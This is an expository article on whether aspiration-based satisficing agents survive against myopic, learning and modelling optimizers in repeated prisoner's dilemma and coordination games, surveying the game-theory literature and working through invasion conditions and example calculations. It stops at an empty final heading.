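# Whether satisficing agents survive competition with optimizing agents in repeated games

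## Satisficers, optimizers and what survival means

In economics and game theory, a satisficer is an agent that settles for a result that is good enough. It repeats an action as long as its payoffs reach a target, called its aspiration level, and tries another action when they fall short. An optimizer picks the action or plan that it expects to yield the highest payoff. Either can be a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program.

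Game theorists have studied satisficers in repeated games mostly by pairing them with each other. Dziubiński and Roy (2007) noted in *Endogenous Selection of Aspiring and Rational Rules in Coordination Games* that little work had paired them with other types of players. Economists have long argued that markets eliminate firms that do not maximize profit, and the same reasoning seems to apply to any agent that stops searching once it is satisfied. Whether satisficers survive depends on the game, the kind of optimizer they face, and how survival is defined.

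### Simon's idea and the basic rule

The idea of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), though he introduced the word "satisfice" a year later. Economic theory at the time assumed a decision maker who knows all the alternatives and can calculate which is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. He suggested a simpler model, in which the agent sorts payoffs into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and takes the first satisfactory alternative it finds. In his example, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one after another, and he can decide whether to take each one without forecasting later offers. The threshold for a satisfactory payoff, called the aspiration level after a term from psychology, can rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and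 fall when they are hard to find. A seller who starts too high therefore lowers his threshold until somebody buys.

In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) report that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the agent knows every possible outcome and its probability. It can do better than more elaborate methods when the agent cannot list what may happen or cannot compute the best choice. A long game against an opponent whose way of learning is unknown looks more like the second case. Simon added in a footnote that one might judge an organism's rationality by "the survival value of its choice mechanism", though he did not pursue the point.

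The house seller's offers do not depend on the price he has in mind. In a repeated game the other player reacts, and this changes the problem. The basic rule for such games has two lines:

1. If the last payoff met the aspiration level, repeat the action; otherwise try another.
2. Move the aspiration level part of the way towards the payoff just received.

Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, write the second line as

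new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff,

where λ, the persistence, lies between 0 and 1. Take a satisficer with an aspiration of 2.5 and a persistence of 0.9. A payoff of 3 satisfies it, so it repeats its action, and its aspiration rises to 2.55. A payoff of 0 would have sent it looking for another action with an aspiration of 2.25. Higher persistence means slower change. If the payoff stays constant, the aspiration closes half of the remaining gap in about 7 rounds at a persistence of 0.9, and in about 69 rounds at 0.99.

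Versions of the rule differ in how agents switch actions and set aspirations. In Crandall and Goodrich's version, a dissatisfied agent draws at random from all its actions, including the one it just played. In the model of Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998), the probability of switching depends on how far the payoff fell short, and aspirations occasionally tremble, meaning they jump at random. Dziubiński and Roy give all satisficers the same fixed aspiration. All these versions require the agent to know only its own actions and payoffs. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1998) point out in *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* that such rules suit players who do not know the structure of the game or the other players' past moves, as well as players who have this information but do not process it.

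### Three kinds of optimizer

The term "optimizer" covers agents that behave very differently against a satisficer. A myopic best responder maximizes only its payoff in the current round, given what it expects the other player to do. Dziubiński and Roy's "rational rule" works this way.

A learning optimizer learns from experience which action earns the most. With Q-learning, a standard method in machine learning, the agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, usually takes the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries others. A regret minimizer adjusts its play so that in the long run it earns at least as much as its best single strategy would have earned against the same moves by the others. This comparison holds the others' moves fixed, though they might have moved differently if the agent had. Crandall and Goodrich observe that regret minimizers tend to ignore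 such reactions and so drift into short-sighted play in many important repeated games.

A modelling optimizer knows or infers the other player's learning rule and plans against it. Crandall and Goodrich examine an extreme case in which the opponent can see the satisficer's current aspiration level and the action it is about to take. Such an agent will treat a satisficer well or badly, depending on which earns it more over the whole match. A myopic best responder can't make this choice because it considers only the current round.

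### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below became standard through the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But both players score less when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

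In a coordination game, the players want to choose the same action. The table below shows the form Dziubiński and Roy use, with 3 and 1 in place of their general payoffs.

| | Other plays H | Other plays L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **L** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the best action depends on what the other player does. A myopic best responder plays H if it believes the other player will play H with probability at least 1/4, and otherwise plays L.

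A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing only their own action. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The coordination game has a good equilibrium, where both players choose H, a poor one, where both choose L, and a third, where both randomize. In the poor equilibrium, both players would gain if they switched to H together, but a player who switched alone would see their payoff drop from 1 to 0.

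An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome is better for everyone. In the coordination game, only the good equilibrium is efficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, every outcome except mutual defection is efficient. Even the lopsided outcomes are efficient, though unfair, because any change would leave the player who is getting 5 with less.

The maximin value is the highest payoff that a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a defector never earns less than that, while a cooperator may earn 0. In the coordination game it is 0, because either action earns nothing if the other player chooses differently. A player that randomizes can sometimes guarantee a higher average payoff. In the coordination game, playing H a quarter of the time yields 0.75 on average against either action. But the player needs the payoff table to find that mixture,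 and a satisficer may not have it, so Crandall and Goodrich judge their agents against the maximin value without randomization.

In a repeated game, a player can make its action depend on what happened before. Two players who each cooperate until the other defects can also be in equilibrium, if they care enough about later rounds. The folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that an indefinitely repeated game can have infinitely many equilibria. Crandall and Goodrich conclude that the concept of equilibrium gives a player little guidance unless the player knows how the others will adapt to each action it might take.

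### Three tests of survival

The most modest test is whether an opponent can exploit the agent within a match. A rule is secure if its long-run average payoff does not fall noticeably below its maximin value against any opponent. For the prisoner's dilemma this means an average of about 1 or better. Security concerns the agent's own payoff only, and an agent can keep well above its maximin value while the other player does better still. If one player always cooperates and the other defects every fourth round, the cooperator averages 2.25 and the defector 3.5. (Steady cooperation is not a secure rule, of course, since a harsher opponent could hold it to 0.)

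A more demanding test is whether the agent earns as much as its rivals across many matches with many partners. Some of those partners will use the same rule, so results in self-play count too. A player that always defects is secure, but it earns only 1 against a copy of itself. Crandall and Goodrich take the idea from Axelrod's work and look for rules that are both secure and efficient. A rule is efficient if, in self-play, it reaches an outcome where no other outcome would make every player better off.

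In the last test, a few optimizers enter a population where satisficers are common and successful rules spread. The outcome depends on four payoffs. V(S,O) is what a satisficer earns per round against an optimizer, V(O,S) is what the optimizer earns in the same match, and V(S,S) and V(O,O) are what each type earns against its own kind. The example below uses the prisoner's dilemma, with partners who stay together for the whole match. The optimizer is a myopic best responder, so it always defects. The satisficer, by assumption, still cooperates with it in one round out of ten.

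| Match | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Satisficer with satisficer, V(S,S) | 3 |
| Satisficer with optimizer, V(S,O) | 0.9 |
| Optimizer with satisficer, V(O,S) | 1.4 |
| Optimizer with optimizer, V(O,O) | 1 |

The 3 in the top row is slightly too high, because Karandikar and colleagues proved only that two satisficers cooperate most of the time if their aspirations move slowly enough and trembles are rare enough.

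In this example the optimizer beats the satisficer whenever the two meet. But in a population with equal numbers of each, a satisficer averages 1.95 and an optimizer 1.2, because satisficers do much better with each other than optimizers do.

When optimizers are very few, almost everybody's partner is a satisficer, and the payoffs against satisficers carry nearly all the weight. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give the general condition, which for this case reads as follows. Satisficers resist a small invasion if

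V(S,S) > V(O,S), or if V(S,S) = V(O,S) and V(S,O) > V(O,O).

In the example, 3 exceeds 1.4, so the invasion fails. The result depends heavily on how often a satisficer cooperates with a partner that always defects. If it cooperates in a fraction p of the rounds, the defector averages 1 + 4p, which exceeds 3 when p is greater than one half. Against a satisficer that cooperated in six rounds out of ten, the defector would average 3.4, so defectors could take over a population of such satisficers even if its members always cooperated with each other.

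The second half of the condition deals with ties, which are common in repeated games. For example, an unconditional cooperator among cooperating satisficers earns 3, the same as they do, so it can enter the population without being selected against.

A rule is evolutionarily stable if it meets the condition against every possible invader. That is a high standard, and computer studies can test a rule only against a list of rivals. Crandall and Goodrich, for instance, used four.

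### How rules spread

The invasion condition covers only the moment when newcomers are rare. To follow the population further, researchers often use replicator dynamics, a model in which the share of a rule grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Nobody has to die or reproduce for this to apply. Hofbauer and Sigmund mention learning and copying among the ways in which a strategy can spread. With two rules, and x as the share of satisficers, the model comes down to one equation:

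rate of change of x = x (1 − x) (P_S − P_O).

P_S is the average payoff of a satisficer at the current mix, x V(S,S) + (1 − x) V(S,O), and P_O is the same average for an optimizer. The factor x (1 − x) makes change slow when either rule is rare, and the sign of the bracketed term determines whether the satisficers' share grows or shrinks.

Unless both rules always earn the same, such a population can go three ways. One rule may do better at every mix and drive out the other. Each may do better when it is rare, in which case the two coexist. Or each may do better when it is common, in which case the starting mix decides which one survives. The example with one cooperative round in ten is of this third kind. A lone satisficer among defectors earns 0.9 against their 1, so satisficers cannot spread when they are very rare. But once they make up more than about 6 percent of the population, they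 meet each other often enough to earn more than the optimizers, and they take over. Optimizers would then need to arrive as about 94 percent of the population to displace them. Coexistence is impossible in the prisoner's dilemma if the optimizer always defects, because a satisficer paired with it earns at most 1, the same as each of two defectors.

All of this assumes a very large population whose members meet at random, and much depends on how long each pair stays together. Crandall and Goodrich let each pair play 200,000 rounds before the scores count, while Dziubiński and Roy constantly rematch agents. Under constant rematching in the prisoner's dilemma, everyone faces the same mix of cooperators and defectors, and defecting earns more against any mix. Dziubiński and Roy note that an optimizer then needs no information to find its best action, so it loses nothing by optimizing, and optimizers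 can never fall behind agents using another rule. This argument fails when partnerships are fixed, because the partner's later moves depend on the agent's earlier ones. A defector and a cooperator who start with identical partners may soon face quite different behaviour.

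## When two satisficers learn to cooperate

The invasion example assumed that two satisficers earn almost 3 a round together, the full reward for mutual cooperation. That figure comes from a theorem in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, by Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998). The result is surprising because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a single round, and a player need not know that there is another player. But it requires that aspirations change slowly and that the same two players keep playing each other. Under other versions of the satisficing rule, the two can end up defecting.

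### What the theorem requires

In this model, a larger shortfall makes a dissatisfied player more likely to switch, but there is always some chance that it repeats its action. Game theorists call this inertia. It matters most in the coordination game. If one player chooses H and the other L, both earn 0 and both are dissatisfied. If both always switched, they would swap actions and fail to coordinate every round. With inertia, one of them eventually repeats its action while the other switches, so their actions match.

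Without trembles, the rare random jumps in aspirations, the players always end up repeating the same pair of actions, and each comes to expect exactly the payoff it gets. In the prisoner's dilemma, any of the four outcomes can persist this way, even one in which a player cooperates every round, gets 0 and has learned to expect 0. Trembles move the players out of these states, some much more easily than others. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if trembles are rare enough and persistence is close enough to 1, both players cooperate nearly all the time, wherever they started. The proof also covers coordination games and games of common interest, and in the prisoner's dilemma it holds however large the reward is for defecting against a cooperator.

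### Why cooperation recovers and defection does not

Suppose both players' aspirations lie somewhere between 1 and 3. The table shows what can happen after each outcome of the prisoner's dilemma.

| Last round | Payoffs (A, B) | Satisfied | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | Both | Both cooperate again |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | A only | B switches, and both defect |
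| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | B only | A switches, and both defect |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | Neither | One switches, both switch, or neither does |

Only mutual cooperation satisfies both players. After any other outcome, play keeps changing until both happen to switch from defection to cooperation in the same round, and from then on they keep cooperating.

Two players that have cooperated for a long time both expect 3. If A's aspiration trembles downwards, A keeps cooperating because 3 is still enough, and the aspiration climbs back. If it trembles upwards to 3.2, A may become dissatisfied and defect. A then earns 5, but B earns 0 and soon starts to defect as well. Both now earn 1 and are dissatisfied, which puts them in the bottom row of the table. A player that returns to cooperation alone gets 0 and goes back to defecting. When both return together, they earn 3 each. A's aspiration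 may still be slightly above 3 then, but the shortfall is so small that A will probably keep cooperating.

If aspirations fall to 1 before the players return to mutual cooperation, mutual defection becomes acceptable to them. When a dissatisfied player switches half the time, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation takes 8 rounds on average. With a persistence of 0.99, an aspiration of 3 takes at least 110 rounds to drop below 1, even if the player earns nothing throughout. With a persistence of 0.9, it could drop that far in 11 rounds. This is why the theorem requires aspirations to adjust slowly.

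Mutual defection is more fragile than mutual cooperation. One tremble can be enough to end it, whereas after one tremble from mutual cooperation, the pair almost always returns to cooperating if persistence is high. Suppose both players have come to expect 1, and A's aspiration trembles up to 1.2. A tries cooperation, earns 0, and goes back to defecting. B earns 5 in that round, which at a persistence of 0.99 lifts B's aspiration from 1 to 1.04. When they next defect together, the payoff of 1 falls short of both aspirations, and they may both switch to cooperating. If they do, each gets 3 and their aspirations start to rise. With shortfalls this small, a joint switch is unlikely in any one round, and the aspirations will often sink back to 1 before it happens, but a later tremble will give the players another chance.

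The lopsided outcome doesn't last either. If the player that gets 0 by cooperating starts to expect a little more, it tries defection and gets at least 1. The other player, used to 5, is now dissatisfied whatever it does. Its aspiration falls while its partner's rises, and once both are between 1 and 3, the table applies again.

### When aspirations stay fixed during the game

This argument depends on B's windfall having made B expect more. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) found in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games* that mutual defection can last when players' aspirations stay fixed during the game.

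In their model, a player chooses each action with some probability. A payoff above the aspiration raises the probability of the action that produced it, and a payoff below the aspiration gives other actions some probability of being chosen. Trembles affect these probabilities instead of the aspirations, for instance when a player forgets its past or a newcomer replaces it. The aspiration is constant but must be consistent, meaning that it equals the average payoff the players earn in the long run when they hold it. One interpretation is that each generation of players expects what the previous one earned.

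In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection meet this requirement. If both players expect just under 3, only mutual cooperation satisfies both, so they end up earning about 3, as expected. If both expect 1, either outcome satisfies them, and the one they play most depends on how many trembles it takes to leave each. A single tremble ends mutual cooperation. If A defects, B gets 0 and starts to defect too, and both then accept a payoff of 1. Returning to cooperation takes two trembles at the same time, because if A alone cooperates, it gets 0 and goes back to defecting, while B is satisfied with 5 and still expects only 1. When trembles are rare, two at once are much rarer, so the pair defects almost all the time and earns the 1 it expected.

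Consistency excludes many outcomes. For example, two players cannot settle into a mixture of cooperation and defection that earns each of them 2, because players who expect 2 will end up cooperating and earn 3. Bendor and colleagues contrast this with the folk theorem, which allows a large range of average payoffs. But they could not rule out some unequal outcomes, in which one player defects more often and averages more than 3 while the other averages between 1 and 3.

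Satisficers do better in the coordination game than in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players choose L and expect 1. If one of them tries H, both earn 0, so both are dissatisfied and they can move to H together. A single tremble is enough to move them from L to H or back. They therefore spend some time earning 3, which raises their average above 1. An aspiration of 1 is then inconsistent with what they earn, so only the good equilibrium remains.

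Four years later Bendor and colleagues turned this difference into a general rule. They call an outcome stable if the players return to it after a single disturbance to one of them. A stable outcome in which each player sticks to one action must be either efficient or what they call a protected Nash equilibrium, where a player that deviates lowers its own payoff but not the other's. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is protected, because a player that switches to cooperation only helps its partner. The poor equilibrium of the coordination game is not protected, because a player that leaves it lowers its partner's payoff from 1 to 0. The rule also applies to markets. In standard models of competition between two firms without capacity limits, the only stable outcome in which each firm sticks to one action is full collusion, which the firms reach without communicating.

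A player in the prisoner's dilemma gives up defection because its partner soon takes the gain away, not because it is unable to find its best action. Bendor and colleagues point out that with one player and a predictable environment, consistent aspirations always lead to the highest payoff available.

### Where aspirations start

If mutual defection can be stable, the players' initial aspirations matter. *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games* (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 2001) shows that this remains true when aspirations adjust only at long intervals. In the model, players keep the same aspirations over many plays, then compare their average payoff with those aspirations and revise them before the next long round. The process can end at an efficient outcome or a protected equilibrium, and it reaches each from a sizeable set of starting aspirations.

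Satisficers are more likely to cooperate if they start with high aspirations. Pazgal (1998), in *Satisficing Leads to Cooperation in Mutual Interests Games*, studied games in which the same outcome is best for everybody, such as the coordination game. He proved that satisficers reach this outcome with a probability close to 1 if their aspirations start high enough and the trembles meet certain conditions. In simulations, the result also held for other kinds of tremble. In the coordination game, no outcome satisfies players who start out expecting 4, so they keep trying actions while their aspirations come down. Once their aspirations fall below 3, only the good equilibrium satisfies them for a long time. Players who start out expecting 0.5 may settle for the first outcome that satisfies them, which could be the poor equilibrium.

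The S-algorithm, which the computer scientists Jeffrey Stimpson and Michael Goodrich adapted from Karandikar and colleagues' satisficing rule, relies entirely on this descent. It has no trembles, so once both players are satisfied, they keep repeating the same actions. Each player acts like Simon's house seller, but the same deal has to satisfy both. If one lowers its aspiration much faster than the other, they may settle on an unequal deal. Crandall and Goodrich later removed the dependence on the starting level by adding trembles that the agent learns to direct towards high payoffs.

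Slow descent makes learning take longer. When the persistence λ is close to 1, the number of rounds the players need grows in proportion to 1/(1 − λ), so raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes learning about ten times slower. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003), in *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, describe this as a trade-off between solution quality and speed. They assume that agents play for many rounds and care about the future. Two such satisficers might still be searching at the end of a match of a few dozen rounds.

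### When temptation is large

Cho and Matsui (2005), in *Learning aspiration in repeated games*, let each player compare its current payoff with an aspiration equal to the simple average of all its past payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players then cooperate in the long run if and only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is modest.

A calculation suggests how a large gain could get in the way. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, which is 5 in the standard game, and leave the other payoffs as they are. Suppose both players have come to expect more than 3 but less than T. Mutual cooperation no longer satisfies them, and the only player that is ever satisfied is one that is exploiting the other. If a dissatisfied player switches half the time, the pair will spend an eighth of its rounds in mutual cooperation, three eighths in mutual defection, and half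 with one player exploiting the other. Each player then averages

3 × 1/8 + 1 × 3/8 + T × 1/4 = 0.75 + T/4.

With T at 5 this comes to 2, so the players are earning less than they expect. Their aspirations fall below 3, and cooperation becomes acceptable. With T above 9 they average more than 3 while they take turns exploiting each other, and their aspirations stay too high for cooperation to satisfy anybody. (The exact threshold depends on how readily players switch.)

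The theorem of Karandikar and colleagues has no such limit, probably because of the weight it gives recent payoffs. In a plain average, the tenth payoff counts for a tenth when it arrives and the hundredth for a hundredth. This is like a persistence that starts low and rises towards 1, so after a long history a run of bad luck hardly moves the aspiration. With a constant persistence, such a run will eventually push both aspirations below 3, though this may take a very long time. Once the pair cooperates, only a tremble can end the cooperation, and trembles are the rarest event in the theorem. A match of realistic length may be too short for the difference between the two rules to appear.

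### Cooperation by chance

The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied this question using a learning rule that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller introduced in the 1950s. Flache and Macy (2002) describe cooperation under this rule as the result of a random walk, in which the players' choices vary by chance until they happen to cooperate often enough for the habit to sustain itself.

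Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated Macy and Flache's simulations and worked out the mathematics. Each player cooperates with some probability, and the aspiration is fixed. After every round the player computes a stimulus s, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive if the payoff exceeded the aspiration and negative if it fell short. If p is the probability of the action it just took, and l is a learning rate between 0 and 1, then

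- after a positive stimulus, new p = p + (1 − p) × l × s;
- after a negative stimulus, new p = p + p × l × s.

Macy and Flache studied one case with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration of 2. A player that exploits its partner gets a stimulus of 1, and the exploited partner gets −1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.5 and mutual defection −0.5. Two states attract the players. In one, both always cooperate, and every round reinforces that choice. In the other, each cooperates with probability 0.37. There the upward and downward pushes on that probability cancel out on average, so players who leave this state tend to drift back.

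They escape this second state only by luck, when both happen to cooperate for a streak of rounds. The learning rate determines how long the streak must be. At a learning rate of 0.5, four mutual cooperations in a row raise the probability of cooperating from 0.37 to about 0.80, while at a rate of 1/16 it takes 36 in a row. An occasional failure to cooperate doesn't necessarily prevent the escape. In some of Macy and Flache's experiments, every run ended in steady cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues found that fast learners reach their final state quickly, while slow learners pass through two phases first.

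An outcome can last only if both players earn more than they aspire to. In this game, no outcome meets this condition when the aspiration level is above 3, so the players never settle. Between 1 and 3, only mutual cooperation meets it. Between 0 and 1, mutual defection does too, and the players may lock into either. This agrees with the findings on low aspirations by Pazgal and by Bendor and colleagues, though the route to cooperation is different.

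Cooperation reached in this way can be fragile. Izquierdo and colleagues report that small amounts of randomness in the players' choices can change the dynamics dramatically. Suppose two players cooperate with certainty and one defects by mistake. At a learning rate of 0.5, both now cooperate with a probability of only 0.5, the defector because defection earned a high payoff and its partner because cooperation earned nothing. At a rate of 1/16, both would still cooperate with a probability of about 0.94. A higher learning rate therefore helps players find cooperation sooner but also makes them lose it more easily. The theorem of Karandikar and colleagues does not apply here, because Bush and Mosteller's rule lacks inertia and the aspirations in this version are fixed.

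Nearly all this work also assumes that a given pair of actions always yields the same payoffs. In practice, two firms that keep their prices high will still have good and bad months, and a satisficer may change course after a bad one. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied this kind of learning with noisy payoffs, which are common in engineering. Cooperation between satisficers is therefore much less certain under noisy payoffs than the theorems for noiseless games might suggest.

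### More players and more actions

Cooperation recovers after a defection only if everybody switches back at about the same time. If each player switches half the time, the chance that all of them switch in a given round of mutual defection is 1 in 4 with two players and 1 in 1,024 with ten. Bendor and colleagues observe that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of players. They add that in a large group a single defection hardly affects anyone else's payoff, so the others have little reason to react to it.

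Stimpson and Goodrich measured the effect in simulations. Each of N agents has M units of a resource and decides how many to give to the group and how many to keep. An agent's payoff is

[(1 − kN) × own contribution + others' contributions] / [N M (1 − k)],

where k, a number between 1/N and 1, sets the value of keeping a unit. If everyone gives everything, each earns 1, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 0. Because kN is greater than 1, an agent always gains by giving less, whatever the others do. With two agents, one unit each and k at 0.6, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector earns 1.25 and a lone cooperator −0.25.

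More choices did fairly little harm. With two agents, a persistence of 0.95 or 0.99, and starting aspirations between 1.5 and 2, the average payoff over 500 games fell as the number of units rose to 20, but it stayed fairly high. The agents mostly ended up just short of full cooperation. With many possible contributions, two satisficers can settle on one of the many outcomes slightly worse than the best one.

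Adding agents reduced payoffs more. With a persistence of 0.99 and moderate numbers of units, increasing the number of agents to ten pushed the average payoff down towards 0.5, which is what they would have earned by contributing at random.

Stimpson and Goodrich also tested learning optimizers, running 200 trials each with groups of two, three and ten Q-learners whose only choice was to give their unit or keep it. The agents usually ended up giving nothing, and cooperation emerged only occasionally. Agents that form beliefs about the others and favour the action with the higher expected payoff did no better. In groups of five, their average payoff fell from 0.5 when they ignored expected payoffs and chose at random to 0.36 when they followed them loosely and 0.012 when they followed them closely. Satisficers thus have an advantage in self-play, but it shrinks as the group grows, and there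 may be little of it left at ten agents.

### When partners change

Random matching removes the mechanism. If A defects and then meets somebody new, the player it exploited can't take the gain away by defecting in the next round. Palomino and Vega-Redondo (1999), in *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, studied a large population in which everyone gets a new partner each round. All players share one aspiration level, which follows a statistic such as the population's average payoff, and the more dissatisfied a player is, the more likely it is to switch actions. The population settles down in the long run, and if players respond strongly enough to disappointment, a constant share of them, always below one half, cooperates.

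One can see where the limit comes from by following the flows in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Let x be the share of cooperators. The average payoff, and so the aspiration, is 1 + 3x − x², which lies between 1 and 3. Two groups are dissatisfied. Defectors who met another defector got 1, which is a little below average, and some of them try cooperation. Cooperators who met a defector got 0, which is further below average, and they switch at a higher rate. In a steady state the two flows are equal:

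(1 − x)² × rate after earning 1 = x (1 − x) × rate after earning 0.

Since the rate on the right is higher, x must be smaller than 1 − x, so fewer than half cooperate. If the rate of switching is proportional to the shortfall, the population balances at about 31 percent cooperators, with an average payoff of 1.84. This is better than the 1 that universal defection would yield, but well short of 3. Cooperation survives only because some disappointed defectors keep trying it again.

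Satisficers of this kind can sustain some cooperation among themselves, but they fail the invasion test because they cannot keep defectors out. In the earlier example, satisficers held out against defectors because they earned 3 with each other. With changing partners they earn much less, and a defector who enters the population earns 5 against every cooperator it meets without facing any reaction. At 31 percent cooperators, the defector would average 0.31 × 5 + 0.69 × 1, or about 2.24, compared with the population's 1.84.

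### Unequal players

In most of these models, the two players face the same payoffs, which is rarely true of competitors in real markets. Unequal payoffs can make cooperation harder, because a weaker player may have little power to punish a stronger one.

In *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2024) let players differ in how much they can contribute and how much their contributions are worth. They compared aspiration-driven learners, who judge a strategy against their own aspiration, with payoff-driven learners, who need to know what strategies others use. The aspiration-driven learners cooperated more over a wide range of inequality. High aspirations especially helped when the more productive players also had more to contribute.

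*The Cooperation Ceiling*, a theoretical paper from June 2026, offers a broader reason for such a difference. It distinguishes "extrinsic" rules, under which players compare themselves with others, from "intrinsic" rules, under which they look only at their own payoffs, and derives a limit on cooperation for purely extrinsic rules. It also proves that learning from a fixed aspiration is purely intrinsic, so the limit does not apply to it. Such learning still does not guarantee cooperation, as the results on random matching show.

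*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* covers ten experimental treatments in which pairs of people contributed to a shared fund. Pairs with unequal endowments tended to cooperate less, except when the more productive person had the larger endowment and the fund's return rose roughly in a straight line with contributions. The advantage that Chen and colleagues found for giving larger endowments to more productive players may therefore not carry over to cases where returns level off or start only after a threshold.

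### Good enough by rank

In all of these models, "good enough" means a payoff above some level. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, define it by rank. An agent is satisfied if its action is among its k best replies to what the others are doing, where k can differ between agents. In a satisficing equilibrium every agent is satisfied in this sense. If k is 1 for everyone, each agent is playing its best reply, and the definition reduces to a Nash equilibrium without randomization. (Crandall and Goodrich use the same term for something else, an outcome that meets every player's aspiration level and that the players therefore repeat.)

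The main attraction of the new definition is that such equilibria nearly always exist. As the number of players grows, the share of games with no Nash equilibrium without randomization approaches about 37 percent. Yet almost all games have an outcome in which every agent but one plays its best reply and the remaining agent plays its best or second-best. Pradelski and Tarbush also show that if each agent keeps choosing among its k best replies to the current situation, with k at least 2, play converges to an equilibrium in almost all large games. However, in some games with at least as many players as actions, every outcome has at least one agent playing its worst reply.

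However, the definition does little to explain cooperation in this section's two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has only two actions. When k is 1, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. When k is 2 for both players, either action is among a player's best two, so every outcome is an equilibrium and mutual cooperation has no special status. In the coordination game, the poor equilibrium qualifies even when k is 1, because each player is making its best reply to the other.

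The two definitions also require different information. A player with an aspiration level needs to see only its own payoff, while a player that ranks its actions has to know what payoff each alternative would have given against the others' current choices. Like a myopic best responder, the ranking player treats those choices as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, satisficers with aspirations between 1 and 3 leave mutual defection because its payoff of 1 is below their aspirations. A player that ranks its actions would be satisfied with defecting there, since it could not have done better by switching alone.

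## A satisficer against an opponent that maximizes each round

Two satisficers can keep cooperating because a defection by one soon lowers both their payoffs. That later loss does not deter a myopic best responder, which always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Against such an opponent, the satisficer's best course is to defect as well and earn 1 per round. It learns this by trial and error, and the optimizer gets a higher payoff each time the satisficer cooperates.

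### The cost of learning to defect

Take a satisficer that starts with an aspiration of 3, perhaps because its last partner cooperated. Its persistence is 0.99, and when dissatisfied it chooses between cooperation and defection at random, as in Crandall and Goodrich's version of the rule. Against constant defection, cooperating pays 0 and defecting pays 1. Both fall short of 3, so the satisficer keeps choosing at random and averages 0.5 per round. The expected gap between its aspiration and 0.5 starts at 2.5 and shrinks by 1 percent each round, so after t rounds

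expected aspiration = 0.5 + 2.5 × 0.99^t.

The aspiration falls to 1 when 0.99^t is 0.2, after about 160 rounds. Chance typically shifts this by only about 7 rounds either way. Defection is then good enough, and the satisficer usually picks it within a round or two and sticks to it. Cooperation can never satisfy it, because an aspiration that starts above 0 cannot reach 0.

During those 160 rounds the satisficer cooperates about 80 times. Each time, it gets 0 and the optimizer gets 5, whereas each would get 1 if both defected. Compared with mutual defection throughout, the satisficer loses about 80 points and the optimizer gains about 320. In a match of n rounds, where n is at least 160, the satisficer ends with about n − 80 points and the optimizer with about n + 320. The loss stops growing once the satisficer has settled, so its long-run average is 1, its maximin value. The satisficer therefore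 meets the standard for security, at least against this opponent.

### How long partners must stay together

Whether optimizers can invade a population of satisficers depends on how much an optimizer earns against a satisficer, compared with what a satisficer earns against another satisficer. Two satisficers that cooperate from the start earn 3n each.

| Rounds in the match | Satisficer against optimizer | Optimizer against satisficer | Each of two cooperating satisficers |
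|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| 160 | 80 | 480 | 480 |
| 200 | 120 | 520 | 600 |
| 800 | 720 | 1,120 | 2,400 |

The satisficers' total of 3n exceeds the optimizer's n + 320 when n is greater than 160. In shorter matches the two totals are equal, because an optimizer facing a satisficer that is still searching gets 5 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 3. Whether optimizers can invade then depends on the second half of the invasion condition. They can, because a satisficer averages 0.5 per round against an optimizer, while another optimizer gets 1. Satisficers therefore resist this kind of optimizer only if partnerships last longer than about 160 rounds. In a match of 800 rounds, the satisficer averages 0.9 per round and the optimizer 1.4, the figures assumed in the first invasion example.

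The threshold depends on the payoffs and the persistence. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 6 instead of 5, the optimizer would gain about 400 points and the threshold would rise to 200 rounds. With a persistence of 0.9, the satisficer would learn to defect in about 15 rounds, and with 0.999, in about 1,600. Slow adjustment helps two satisficers learn to cooperate, but it also makes each of them easier for a defector to exploit.

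### What the calculation neglects

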